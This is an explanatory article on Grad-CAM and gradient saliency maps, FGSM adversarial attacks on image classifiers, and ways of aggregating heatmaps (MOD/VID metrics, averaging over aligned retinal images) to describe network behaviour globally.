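# Aggregating saliency maps to explain the global behaviour of convolutional networks under adversarial attack

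## Heatmaps, adversarial examples and global explanations

A convolutional network is the type of neural network behind most image-recognition software. Given a photograph, it returns a score for every class it has learned, such as "chow" or "Egyptian cat", but doesn't explain the scores. A saliency map (also called an attribution map or heatmap) is an attempt to explain one of the network's outputs. It is an array that scores each part of the image by its importance to that output. Software usually lays the map over the photograph in colour, with red for high scores and blue for low ones.

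Each saliency map describes one output for one image. Researchers have tried to combine many maps to describe the network as a whole, including how it behaves on images altered to fool it. The value of such a description depends a good deal on how the individual maps are computed.

### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer slides a small window, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values inside it, using the same weights at each position. Each set of weights is called a filter, and its outputs form a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. A layer has many filters, so it produces a stack of feature maps, one per channel. The next layer takes this stack as input, which lets later layers combine simple patterns like edges into eyes or ears.

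The grids usually get smaller in later layers. *Image classification*, a chapter in the 2025 textbook Deep Learning with Python, describes a small digit-reading network that first turns a 28 × 28 image into 64 feature maps of 26 × 26. Its last convolutional layer produces 256 maps of 3 × 3. The network then averages each of those maps to a single number, and a final layer combines the 256 numbers into ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

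In a network like this, the last convolutional layer is the last to keep spatial information. Its top-left cell still corresponds to the top left of the image, but the averaging in the next step removes this correspondence.

### Plain gradient maps

The simplest saliency map measures how much a class score would move if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, then the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A real network is nowhere near linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

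$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, keep the largest value across the three colour channels. Computing the gradient requires one backward pass through the network (backpropagation, also used to compute gradients during training).

A gradient map shows the pixels where a small change would move the score the most, and it tends to look noisy. For this reason, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, mostly showed a smoothed variant that averages the gradients of 100 noisy copies of each image. Gradient maps for two different classes in the same photograph can also be nearly identical, which makes it hard to learn why the network chose one class over the other.

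### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. In its method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, the user first chooses a target class $c$, the class whose score the map is for. This can be any class, not just the one the network predicts.

Let $y^c$ be the score of the target class before softmax, and $A^k$ the feature map of channel $k$. Backpropagation gives the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM averages those derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each map, which leaves one weight per channel:

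$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A toy case shows all of it. Take two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid, one whose filter responded at the top left and one whose filter responded at the bottom right:

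$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the derivatives for the four cells of $A^1$ are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Their mean, 0.5, is the weight of the first channel. For $A^2$ suppose they are −0.4, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, with a mean of −0.25. Then

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

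and only the top left lights up. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because they want the evidence for the class, and negative cells probably belong to some other object. Without this step their maps located objects less well.

The heatmap depends on the target class. For a rival class with weights of −0.5 and 0.25, the same image and feature maps would give a heatmap with a single value of 0.5 at the bottom right. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a worked example for the software library Keras, computes separate heatmaps for "chow" and "Egyptian cat" from a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network's scores for the two classes are close, at 4.61 and 4.38.

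Two cosmetic steps remain, and they matter more than they seem to. The raw map is tiny, 14 × 14 for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell stands for a 16 × 16 patch. Software enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring cells. Stretched to 3 × 3, the toy map becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0.5&0.25&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

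The soft blobs in published heatmaps come largely from this step. The code also divides the map by its maximum, so the highest value is always 1. In the toy case, this raises the rival class's peak from 0.5 to 1, so it appears in the same red as the first class's peak.

Implementations also differ in how they treat the softmax. fchollet removes it, as in the original method, while Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* takes the gradient of the softmax probability. The two versions may give different maps, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

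A saliency map should be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the network's output depends on. A heatmap that neatly covers the dog in an image looks right to a person, but that doesn't show it is faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the entire network, which nobody can read, so any usable heatmap must leave something out. Grad-CAM omits, among other things, where within a feature map the derivative was large. Both Grad-CAM and the plain gradient map remain in use despite such limits. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of AI-written lecture notes, covers them one after the other.

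### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that the network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way to make one, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

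Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $J$ the loss, which training reduces. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. The attack strength ε is therefore the largest change the attack may make to any pixel.

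With ε = 0.05 and pixel values between 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.50 with a gradient of 3.1 moves to 0.55. A pixel at 0.20 with a gradient of −0.002 moves to 0.15, although changing it barely affects the loss. A pixel at 0.98 with a positive gradient would move to 1.03, which is outside the allowed range, so in practice the attack clips it to 1, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

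FGSM is closely related to the plain gradient map, since both use gradients with respect to the input pixels. FGSM differentiates the loss and keeps only the sign of each gradient value, while the gradient map differentiates a class score and keeps only the magnitude.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small steps can do damage. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 inputs, the shift is about 10.5 when ε = 0.007 and every weight has size 0.01. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the output by only about 0.03, because it mostly cancels out. From this they argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. This explanation has held up less well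 than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one.

The attack works whatever the reason. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and drove one type of network to an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, for ε between 2 and 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale (roughly 0.008 to 0.125 on a 0–1 scale). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the attack succeeds more often with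 a larger ε, but the changes to the image are easier to see.

Iterated attacks are much stronger than FGSM, which takes only one step. They take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back whenever it strays beyond ε. Zhang and Zhu used an iterated attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Their ordinary network classified 94.52% of the clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Their most resistant network kept 44.81% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on clean images dropped to 86.27%.

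All of these attacks need gradients. A white-box attack uses those of the network under test, while a transferred attack uses another network's gradients to make the images, then reuses them on the network under test. Transferred attacks work surprisingly often, though usually less well than white-box ones. The MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed on itself and 40.9% of those computed on an adversarially trained network. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of attack against five face-recognition networks. They computed all the transferred attacks on one of the five, ResNet50, so the "transferred" attack on ResNet50 itself was a white-box one.

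### Comparing two heatmaps

Showing that an attack changed a heatmap requires a measure of how different two heatmaps are, and a common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM). *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced SSIM to judge how badly compression or noise had damaged a picture. It compares structure, whereas older measures added up pixel errors. Within each small window, SSIM compares the two images' average brightness, their contrast, and the pattern of light and dark that remains after adjusting for brightness and contrast. It multiplies the three results and averages over all the windows. Brightening a whole photograph slightly produces an error at every pixel but barely lowers SSIM.

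Identical images have an SSIM of 1. Unrelated patterns score near 0, and the score is negative when one image is light where the other is dark. Chakraborty and colleagues convert SSIM into a dissimilarity score, NISSIM = (1 − SSIM)/2, which runs from 0 for identical heatmaps to 1. Heatmaps with no structure in common have a NISSIM of only 0.5, so the middle of the scale is easy to misread.

Whichever such score they use, researchers must still choose which two heatmaps to compare. If an attack changes the prediction from "boxer" to "airliner", the heatmap for the attacked image can be computed for either class. Selvaraju and colleagues used the original classes in their adversarial test. Using the newly predicted class changes both the image and the target class, so a difference between the heatmaps could come from either.

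### From one image to the whole network

A heatmap is a local explanation because it explains one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the network behaves over a whole set of inputs. In *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021) distinguish between asking what the network treats as evidence in a particular image and asking what it tends to focus on when it makes a certain kind of prediction.

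People want global explanations because a local explanation exists only once the image has arrived, when there may be no expert available to look at it. A hospital would rather find out beforehand whether its network relies on a shortcut, a feature such as a watermark that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Image collections run from tens of thousands of pictures to hundreds of millions, so in practice people look at a few heatmaps instead of going through all those for a test set.

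Inspecting a few heatmaps is sometimes enough to reveal a network's global behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and found that its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the set, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. They had drawn a global conclusion from a handful of local explanations, and they could check it by fixing the data and retraining.

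Without such a check, the method is unreliable. Heatmaps and datasets are both noisy, and Engelmann and colleagues describe how confirmation bias leads people to dismiss real patterns they didn't expect and accept flukes that fit their expectations. Anyone who picks six heatmaps for a publication runs the same risk. Adversarial examples increase it because each image has a clean version and another version for each attack strength. With enough pairs to choose from, it is easy to find a few where the heatmap changes dramatically, or a few where it stays the same.

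Researchers have taken four approaches. Chakraborty and colleagues measure how far each heatmap shifts under attack and average the shifts, using scores they call mean observed dissimilarity (MOD) and variation in dissimilarity (VID). Engelmann and colleagues average the heatmaps themselves, which makes sense when all the images share one coordinate system, as retinal scans do, or when someone has labelled the regions, so that noses can be matched wherever they appear in the frame. A third approach is to group the heatmaps, in the hope that behaviour the network shows on only a few images will appear as a small cluster instead of being lost in an average. The fourth and most sceptical approach is to ignore location and study features instead, by identifying which textures or object parts the network responds to and which of those responses an attack switches on or off.

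## Measuring the average shift of heatmaps under attack

The most direct way to use heatmaps of single images to describe a whole network is to compare each clean image's heatmap with that of its attacked copy, then average the differences over a test set. Chakraborty and colleagues from EURECOM, a French research institute, presented this method at a workshop in New Orleans in June 2022. They wanted to know why networks fail under attack, whether some architectures are more robust than others, and whether a metric could describe a network's behaviour under attack.

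The method has several advantages. It uses every image in the test set, so researchers can't select only the heatmaps that support their argument. Each image is its own control, because the attacked copy shows the same face in the same place and differs only by the perturbation. The images don't need to share a coordinate system, since the method never compares one person's photograph with another's. It also doesn't require people to label regions or judge heatmaps. Because the strength of FGSM is adjustable, researchers can track how the shift changes as the attack gets stronger.

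### Five face-recognition networks

VGGFace2 contains 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people, taken from Google image search. Chakraborty and colleagues picked 50 of those people at random and trained five networks to tell them apart, using 80% of the photographs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. All five networks had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so Chakraborty and colleagues trained only the fully connected layers at the end, for 60 passes through the data. The convolutional layers, from which Grad-CAM builds its heatmaps, therefore kept the filters learned on ImageNet.

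The paper classes three of the networks as deep. VGG16 is a plain stack of 16 layers, while ResNet50 and ResNet101 are much longer and have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. The other two, InceptionNet v3 and XceptionNet, count as wide because they run several operations side by side within a layer.

For the main attack, Chakraborty and colleagues ran FGSM on ResNet50 and stored one perturbation per test photograph. They scaled each perturbation to four strengths (ε = 0.01, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1) and tested all five networks on the resulting four test sets. They did all of this both with and without a preprocessing step that aligns and crops the faces. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the result without preprocessing before the slash and the result with preprocessing after it.

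| Network | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.89 / 87.54 | 91.55 / 85.60 | 90.87 / 85.21 | 89.86 / 84.82 | 89.86 / 84.43 |
| ResNet50 | 90.54 / 94.16 | 91.89 / 94.55 | 88.51 / 90.66 | 78.04 / 85.21 | 70.60 / 75.09 |
| ResNet101 | 90.87 / 93.38 | 92.22 / 93.38 | 89.18 / 87.15 | 75.33 / 84.82 | 61.82 / 77.43 |
| InceptionNet v3 | 88.51 / 85.21 | 88.51 / 84.82 | 57.09 / 66.92 | 35.13 / 47.85 | 25.33 / 29.96 |
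| XceptionNet | 92.56 / 89.49 | 92.56 / 90.27 | 81.41 / 71.20 | 69.59 / 59.14 | 56.41 / 45.13 |

The test sets are small. The percentages are all consistent with 296 photographs without preprocessing and 257 with it, or five to six per person, so each photograph accounts for about a third of a percentage point. ResNet50's apparent improvement at ε = 0.01, from 90.54% to 91.89%, is a difference of four photographs.

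The strong attacks affected some networks far more than others. At ε = 0.1, InceptionNet v3 recognised only about a quarter of the faces, while VGG16 got six fewer photographs right than before the attack. The two wide networks came last with and without preprocessing. Chakraborty and colleagues write that preprocessing helped all five networks, but on clean images it helped only the two ResNets, and at ε = 0.1 it lowered XceptionNet's accuracy by 11 points.

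The attack had no effect on ResNet50 at ε = 0.01. This is odd because the attack was white-box for this network, and the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports error rates above 60% on ImageNet at about this strength. The paper does not explain the result.

### From two heatmaps to MOD and VID

Every clean photograph now has a Grad-CAM heatmap, and so does each of its four attacked copies. SSIM compares the clean heatmap $x$ with an attacked one $y$. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), which uses the same index on heatmaps, gives the formula for it:

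$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average values of the two heatmaps, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be high in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

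Chakraborty and colleagues treat the clean heatmap as the "ground truth". This follows *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment*, in which Wang, Bovik and colleagues say that the index can measure the quality of one image if the other is perfect. A clean heatmap isn't perfect in that sense, but treating it as the reference doesn't affect the score, because SSIM gives the same value whichever image comes first.

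Chakraborty and colleagues then convert each SSIM value to NISSIM, or (1 − SSIM)/2. To illustrate the scale, we can treat a 2 × 2 heatmap with a 1 at the top left and zeros elsewhere as a single window and leave out SSIM's constants. If an attack moves the peak to the opposite corner, the averages and variances stay the same but the covariance becomes negative, so SSIM is −0.33 and NISSIM is 0.67. If the peak stays and an equally strong one appears in the opposite corner, SSIM is 0.46 and NISSIM is 0.27. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real heatmaps are larger and SSIM is computed window by window.

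Mean observed dissimilarity is the average of NISSIM over the $N$ images of one attacked test set:

$$\mathrm{MOD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{NISSIM}_i$$

For the two toy cases it would be 0.47. Each network gets one MOD value per attack strength. Variation in dissimilarity then describes how much the dissimilarity changes from one strength to another. The paper defines it as

$$m_h=\frac{1}{eps}\sum \mathrm{NISSIM}_{eps},\qquad \mathrm{VID}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum(\mathrm{NISSIM}_{eps}-m_h)^2}{eps}}$$

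The notation is confusing because *eps* stands for a level of attack in the subscripts but has to be the number of levels in the denominators. The text describes VID as a variance, but the square root makes it a standard deviation. The formula also has no index for the image, so a reader could apply it to each photograph separately or to the averages at each level. Chakraborty and colleagues publish no numbers for VID, only plotted distributions.

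The published MOD values are enough to calculate VID from the averages. For VGG16, the values at the four attack strengths are 0.0989, 0.1174, 0.1220 and 0.1274, with a mean of 0.1164. The deviations from the mean are −0.0175, 0.0010, 0.0056 and 0.0110. VID, the square root of the mean squared deviation, is about 0.011. For ResNet50, the mean is 0.2327, the deviations are −0.1050, 0.0090, 0.0367 and 0.0593, and VID is about 0.063. Including the clean images as a fifth level, with a dissimilarity of 0, would raise VID to 0.048 for VGG16 and 0.109 for ResNet50. The next table shows the published MOD values, rounded, and the VID calculated from them over the four non-zero strengths.

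| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 | VID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.127 | 0.011 |
| ResNet50 | 0.128 | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.292 | 0.063 |
| ResNet101 | 0.085 | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.262 | 0.069 |
| InceptionNet v3 | 0.161 | 0.276 | 0.297 | 0.296 | 0.056 |
| XceptionNet | 0.162 | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.047 |
| Mean of the five | 0.127 | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.251 | |

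ResNet50's MOD of 0.292 at the strongest attack corresponds to a mean SSIM of 1 − 2 × 0.292 = 0.416, so its clean and attacked heatmaps still had a fair amount of structure in common. VGG16's MOD of 0.127 corresponds to a mean SSIM of 0.745.

The shift doesn't grow in proportion to the attack. Averaged over the five networks, MOD at ε = 0.01 is already half its value at ε = 0.1, although accuracy has hardly changed at the weaker strength. This matters for whether the shift explains the failures. It is hard to judge how large a MOD of 0.127 is without knowing how random noise would affect the heatmaps, or allowing for the networks' different map resolutions.

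A low VID is a good sign only if MOD is low too. ResNet101 has the highest VID in the table, but mostly because its heatmaps changed so little under the weakest attack. XceptionNet ranks as the second most stable network by VID, after VGG16, because its heatmaps had already shifted a long way at ε = 0.01. A network whose MOD jumped to 0.28 at the weakest attack and stayed there would have a VID of zero. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend reading the two measures together, and they call MOD inconclusive by itself.

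### The shifting region of participation

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that all five networks fail in the same way. Under attack, some parts of the photograph drop out of the decision and others start to contribute, which they call a shift in the "region of participation". Sometimes the highlighted region grows or shrinks, and sometimes the background lights up. They call the phenomenon "non-deterministic", by which they mean that nobody can predict where the region will go for a given adversarial example. (FGSM and Grad-CAM are both ordinary deterministic calculations, so the same photograph and the same trained network would produce the same shift again.)

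They also looked at heatmaps from every layer, this time with white-box attacks computed on each network. The heatmaps come from one photograph of a person whom the networks mistook for someone else. InceptionNet v3's heatmaps had highlighted the forehead more than the rest of the face, and some of the highlighted and unhighlighted regions swapped as ε increased. XceptionNet's highlighted regions spread into the background. ResNet101 seemed more resilient, with fewer visible shifts, while the shift was clear in VGG16.

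The MOD table supports the claim that heatmaps shift in all five networks, but it gives less support to the claim that wide networks shift more than deep ones. At ε = 0.01 the two wide networks have the largest values. At ε = 0.1, ResNet50 has a higher MOD than XceptionNet, and most of the remaining gap between deep and wide networks comes from VGG16. The difference in accuracy is much clearer, and Chakraborty and colleagues partly make this point when they write that deep networks perform better for a similar shift. But they compared three deep networks with two wide ones, and these five designs differ in many ways besides depth and width.

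Chakraborty and colleagues rank VGG16 as the most stable network. It has the lowest VID and, at every attack strength except the weakest, the lowest MOD. But these averages come from perturbations computed on ResNet50, so VGG16 may be robust, or perturbations made for a ResNet may be less effective against it. The clear shift in VGG16's white-box heatmaps suggests the second explanation, though those heatmaps come from a single photograph. Averages over white-box attacks on each of the five networks would help settle the question. The researchers computed such attacks but published no averages for them.

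The ranking could also depend on which class the heatmaps were computed for, which the paper doesn't specify. If it was the predicted class, every successful attack changed that class as well as the image. VGG16's predictions rarely changed, so its heatmaps would have kept the same class more often than InceptionNet v3's, and would look more stable for that reason alone.

Chakraborty and colleagues intended MOD and VID for work on defences. They suggest computing both metrics during robust training, which aims to protect a network against attacks, but their study does not include such training.

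### Later versions of the average

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built on this work most directly in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, though they used neither MOD nor VID. They were studying detectors that flag inputs unlike a network's training data, and they tested the claim that misclassification goes with a heatmap shift. Their tests used ImageNet and smaller datasets, with stronger attacks than FGSM. For each pair of clean and attacked images, they computed the SSIM and the mean squared difference between the heatmaps. They then plotted the distribution of pairs over these two scores instead of reducing the results to one mean.

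One of the attacks, DeepFool, treats the boundary between two classes as if it were flat and looks for the smallest change that carries the image across it. It succeeded on 100% of the images for every network and dataset tested, yet many of the attacked images had nearly the same heatmap as the clean originals, while many others had a very different one. The plots show these two groups, which an average would have hidden by putting DeepFool somewhere in the middle.

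Lorenz and colleagues nevertheless added the shift to their definition of an adversarial example, which now requires the two heatmaps to be unequal. This condition is very weak because it sets no minimum difference, and almost any change to an image will alter its heatmap a little.

Researchers can also average the shift separately for each layer. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) drew five random images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and tried to make adversarial versions for VGG16. They succeeded for 48% of the images. For every convolutional layer, they compared the clean and attacked heatmaps by cosine similarity, which treats each heatmap as one long vector and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. They also made copies of the images with random noise of the same mean and spread as the adversarial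 perturbation.

Adversarial perturbations changed the heatmaps more than random noise did at every strength, and the differences tended to be larger in deeper layers. The heatmaps changed most at the first convolutional layers of VGG16's fourth and fifth blocks. Strength had a less regular effect than in the MOD table, since perturbations at a quarter of their original size changed the heatmaps about as much as those at two or four times that size.

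Renkhoff and colleagues count a layer as compromised if its heatmap changes more than the median change under random noise. By that rule, adversarial examples compromised a layer in roughly 40% to 80% of cases, depending on attack strength. This threshold is low, because half of the noisy images exceed it by definition. Some adversarial examples fooled the network without compromising any layer.

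Other researchers have used averages of this kind where nobody is attacking the input at all:

- *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* compares the heatmaps of a network with those of its quantized version, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory. Besides SSIM it measures how far the top 20% of pixels in the two heatmaps overlap, and it averages this over all the images.
- *Through the Static* (2025) studies networks that classify malware from pictures of its code. It computes SSIM between two networks' heatmaps for the same malware family, then averages over the families to see how far the networks agree.
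- *DiffGradCAM* (2025) compares heatmaps from before and after a network's fine-tuning. It averages the squared differences for each architecture and adds a rank test, to check whether a gap between two averages could be due to chance. Chakraborty and colleagues ran no such test on their MOD values.

The average shift depends on the method used to produce the heatmaps as well as on the network. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (2025) shows this for noise by comparing the heatmaps of clean and noisy images for several relatives of Grad-CAM.

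An earlier experiment used a similar average to rank saliency methods. *Visual explanation of black-box model* (2021) introduced SIDU and compared it with Grad-CAM and RISE on images attacked with FGSM at ε between 0.007 and 0.5. It measured each method's heatmaps against eye-tracking maps of where people had looked, instead of the network's own clean heatmap. SIDU stayed closest to the human maps at every attack strength, which the paper interpreted as robustness of the explanation method. Chakraborty and colleagues instead kept the saliency method fixed, varied the network, and interpreted their averages as properties of the networks. Their five networks might have ranked differently with another saliency method.

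*Explainability-Driven Defense*, by Wang, Uddin and colleagues, cites Chakraborty and colleagues as an example of Grad-CAM in use, but its own defence works on one heatmap at a time. It hides the parts of each training image that Grad-CAM marks as unimportant or unstable, then retrains the network on the masked images. This raised accuracy under FGSM attack.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), published four years later, comes closest to the proposed use in robust training. It trained the same networks both normally and adversarially, and averaged the SSIM between clean and noisy saliency maps over 1,000 test images. It used gradient-based maps instead of Grad-CAM, and random noise instead of an attack. It kept only images that all the networks classified correctly, and only noise that left the prediction unchanged. These restrictions keep the target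 class from changing and make the comparison between networks fairer than in the face-recognition experiment.

Adversarial training made the heatmaps more stable on all three image collections. Blurring the feature maps after an early layer during that training made the heatmaps more stable still. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3%. So far, the more robust networks show smaller shifts, as Chakraborty and colleagues would have hoped.

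Bhusal and colleagues also computed relative output stability, which measures the change in a saliency map relative to the change in the network's class scores. Lower scores are better, and adversarial training raised them. For plain gradient maps, the score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks' maps changed less overall but more for a given change in the output.

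## Averaging within shared coordinates or named regions

MOD measures how much heatmaps change under attack, but not which parts of the image gain or lose importance. Averaging the heatmaps pixel by pixel would keep the locations, but with ordinary photographs it tends to produce a blur. If a dog's face is at the top left of one photograph and the bottom right of the next, the average heatmap for a network that relies entirely on faces will have two faint patches. Over a thousand photographs, the average would mostly reflect where dogs tend to appear in the frame.

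An average of heatmaps therefore means something only if the images share coordinates or somebody has labelled their regions.

### Images that share coordinates

Engelmann and colleagues call a type of image aligned if each pixel shows the same relative position on the object in every image. Brain scans become aligned once software has fitted them to a standard brain, and chest X-rays are roughly aligned from the start. Retinal photographs need only a horizontal flip of all the right eyes. To check this, the researchers averaged 1,714 of the photographs. The optic disc, a bright spot where blood vessels pass through the retina, was still visible in the average, though it appeared twice if the right eyes weren't flipped.

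Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had already averaged maps of chest X-rays. They suspected that networks diagnose pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

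A network trained to name the hospital system was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. To locate the evidence, the researchers applied the network's final weights separately to each cell of its last 7 × 7 grid and averaged the resulting probabilities over 100 NIH X-rays. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and the corners contributed most. The average didn't show what this evidence was, but heatmaps of individual X-rays revealed that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

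Engelmann and colleagues worked with 13,047 retinal photographs from a hospital in Himeji, Japan. They kept the healthy eyes and those with any of the three most common diseases, and trained a small network, ResNet18, to detect each disease. Its AUC on new patients was 0.98 for retinal detachment, 0.93 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.92 for glaucoma. For each disease $l$ they then averaged the Grad-CAM heatmaps $E_i^l$ of the $n(l)$ images that really showed it:

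$$E^l=\frac{1}{n(l)}\sum_{i=1}^{n(l)}\hat p_i(l)\,E_i^l$$

The weight $\hat p_i(l)$ is the network's predicted probability of the disease. Heatmaps are very noisy when this probability is low, so they count for less. Suppose two images have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and heatmap values of 0.8 and 0.2 at some pixel. The weighted average is (0.72 + 0.06)/2 = 0.39, while the plain average is 0.5. Because the formula divides by the number of images instead of the sum of the weights, a disease with lower predicted probabilities also gets a fainter map.

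The three maps mostly match what doctors know about the diseases:

- Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its map centres on the optic disc. It also has some importance at the left and right edges of the retina.
- Diabetic retinopathy can leave signs anywhere on the retina but often does so near the optic disc. Its map is strongest there, with more importance elsewhere than in the glaucoma map.
- Retinal detachment tends to occur in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the map highlights this area. It also highlights the bottom right corner of the photograph, where there is no retina at all.

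Engelmann and colleagues could not explain the glaucoma map's bright edges. They later learned of clinical reports of changes on one side of the retina in glaucoma, but were unsure whether these matched the map. Heatmaps are generally hard to judge by medical knowledge because an unexpected patch may be an artefact, noise or a discovery.

### Erasing and restoring the retina

To test whether the network used the highlighted areas, Engelmann and colleagues averaged the three disease maps into one overall map and ranked the pixels by importance. They replaced the least important 5% of pixels with random noise, then the next 5%, and so on until they had replaced the whole image. At every step they measured the AUC for each disease without retraining the network. Then they started from a blank image and restored the pixels, again beginning with the least important. They call the test Progressive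 Erasing Plus Progressive Restoration, or PEPPR.

Erasing shows whether the most important regions are enough for a good diagnosis, while restoring shows whether the supposedly unimportant regions also contain useful information, perhaps because the same signs of disease appear in several places.

Erasing half the image barely reduced performance. For glaucoma, the most important 5% of the pixels were enough for an AUC above 0.8, which is consistent with a disease confined to the optic disc. As the researchers restored the image, the AUC rose almost steadily for all three diseases. The network detected glaucoma fairly well from the periphery alone, but its AUC still jumped when they restored the last 5%, which contained the optic disc.

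With only the least important 5% of the pixels, the AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7. It should have been close to 0.5, because these pixels don't show the retina. Engelmann and colleagues suspect an artefact in the data and recommend investigating it before anyone uses such a network on patients. They also point out that the network works well without those pixels. However, it may still use them when they are present.

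PEPPR is better evidence for the overall map than for the maps of single diseases. Engelmann and colleagues ranked the pixels by the overall map only, so they didn't separately test the bright edges in the glaucoma map or the empty corner in the map for retinal detachment. They also didn't compare their ranking with a simpler one, such as erasing from the edges inwards, which might have done nearly as well because most of the useful information is near the middle of these photographs. The noise also complicates the results, because the noisy patches used in training covered at most 40% of an image, so the nearly blank images were unlike anything the network was trained on.

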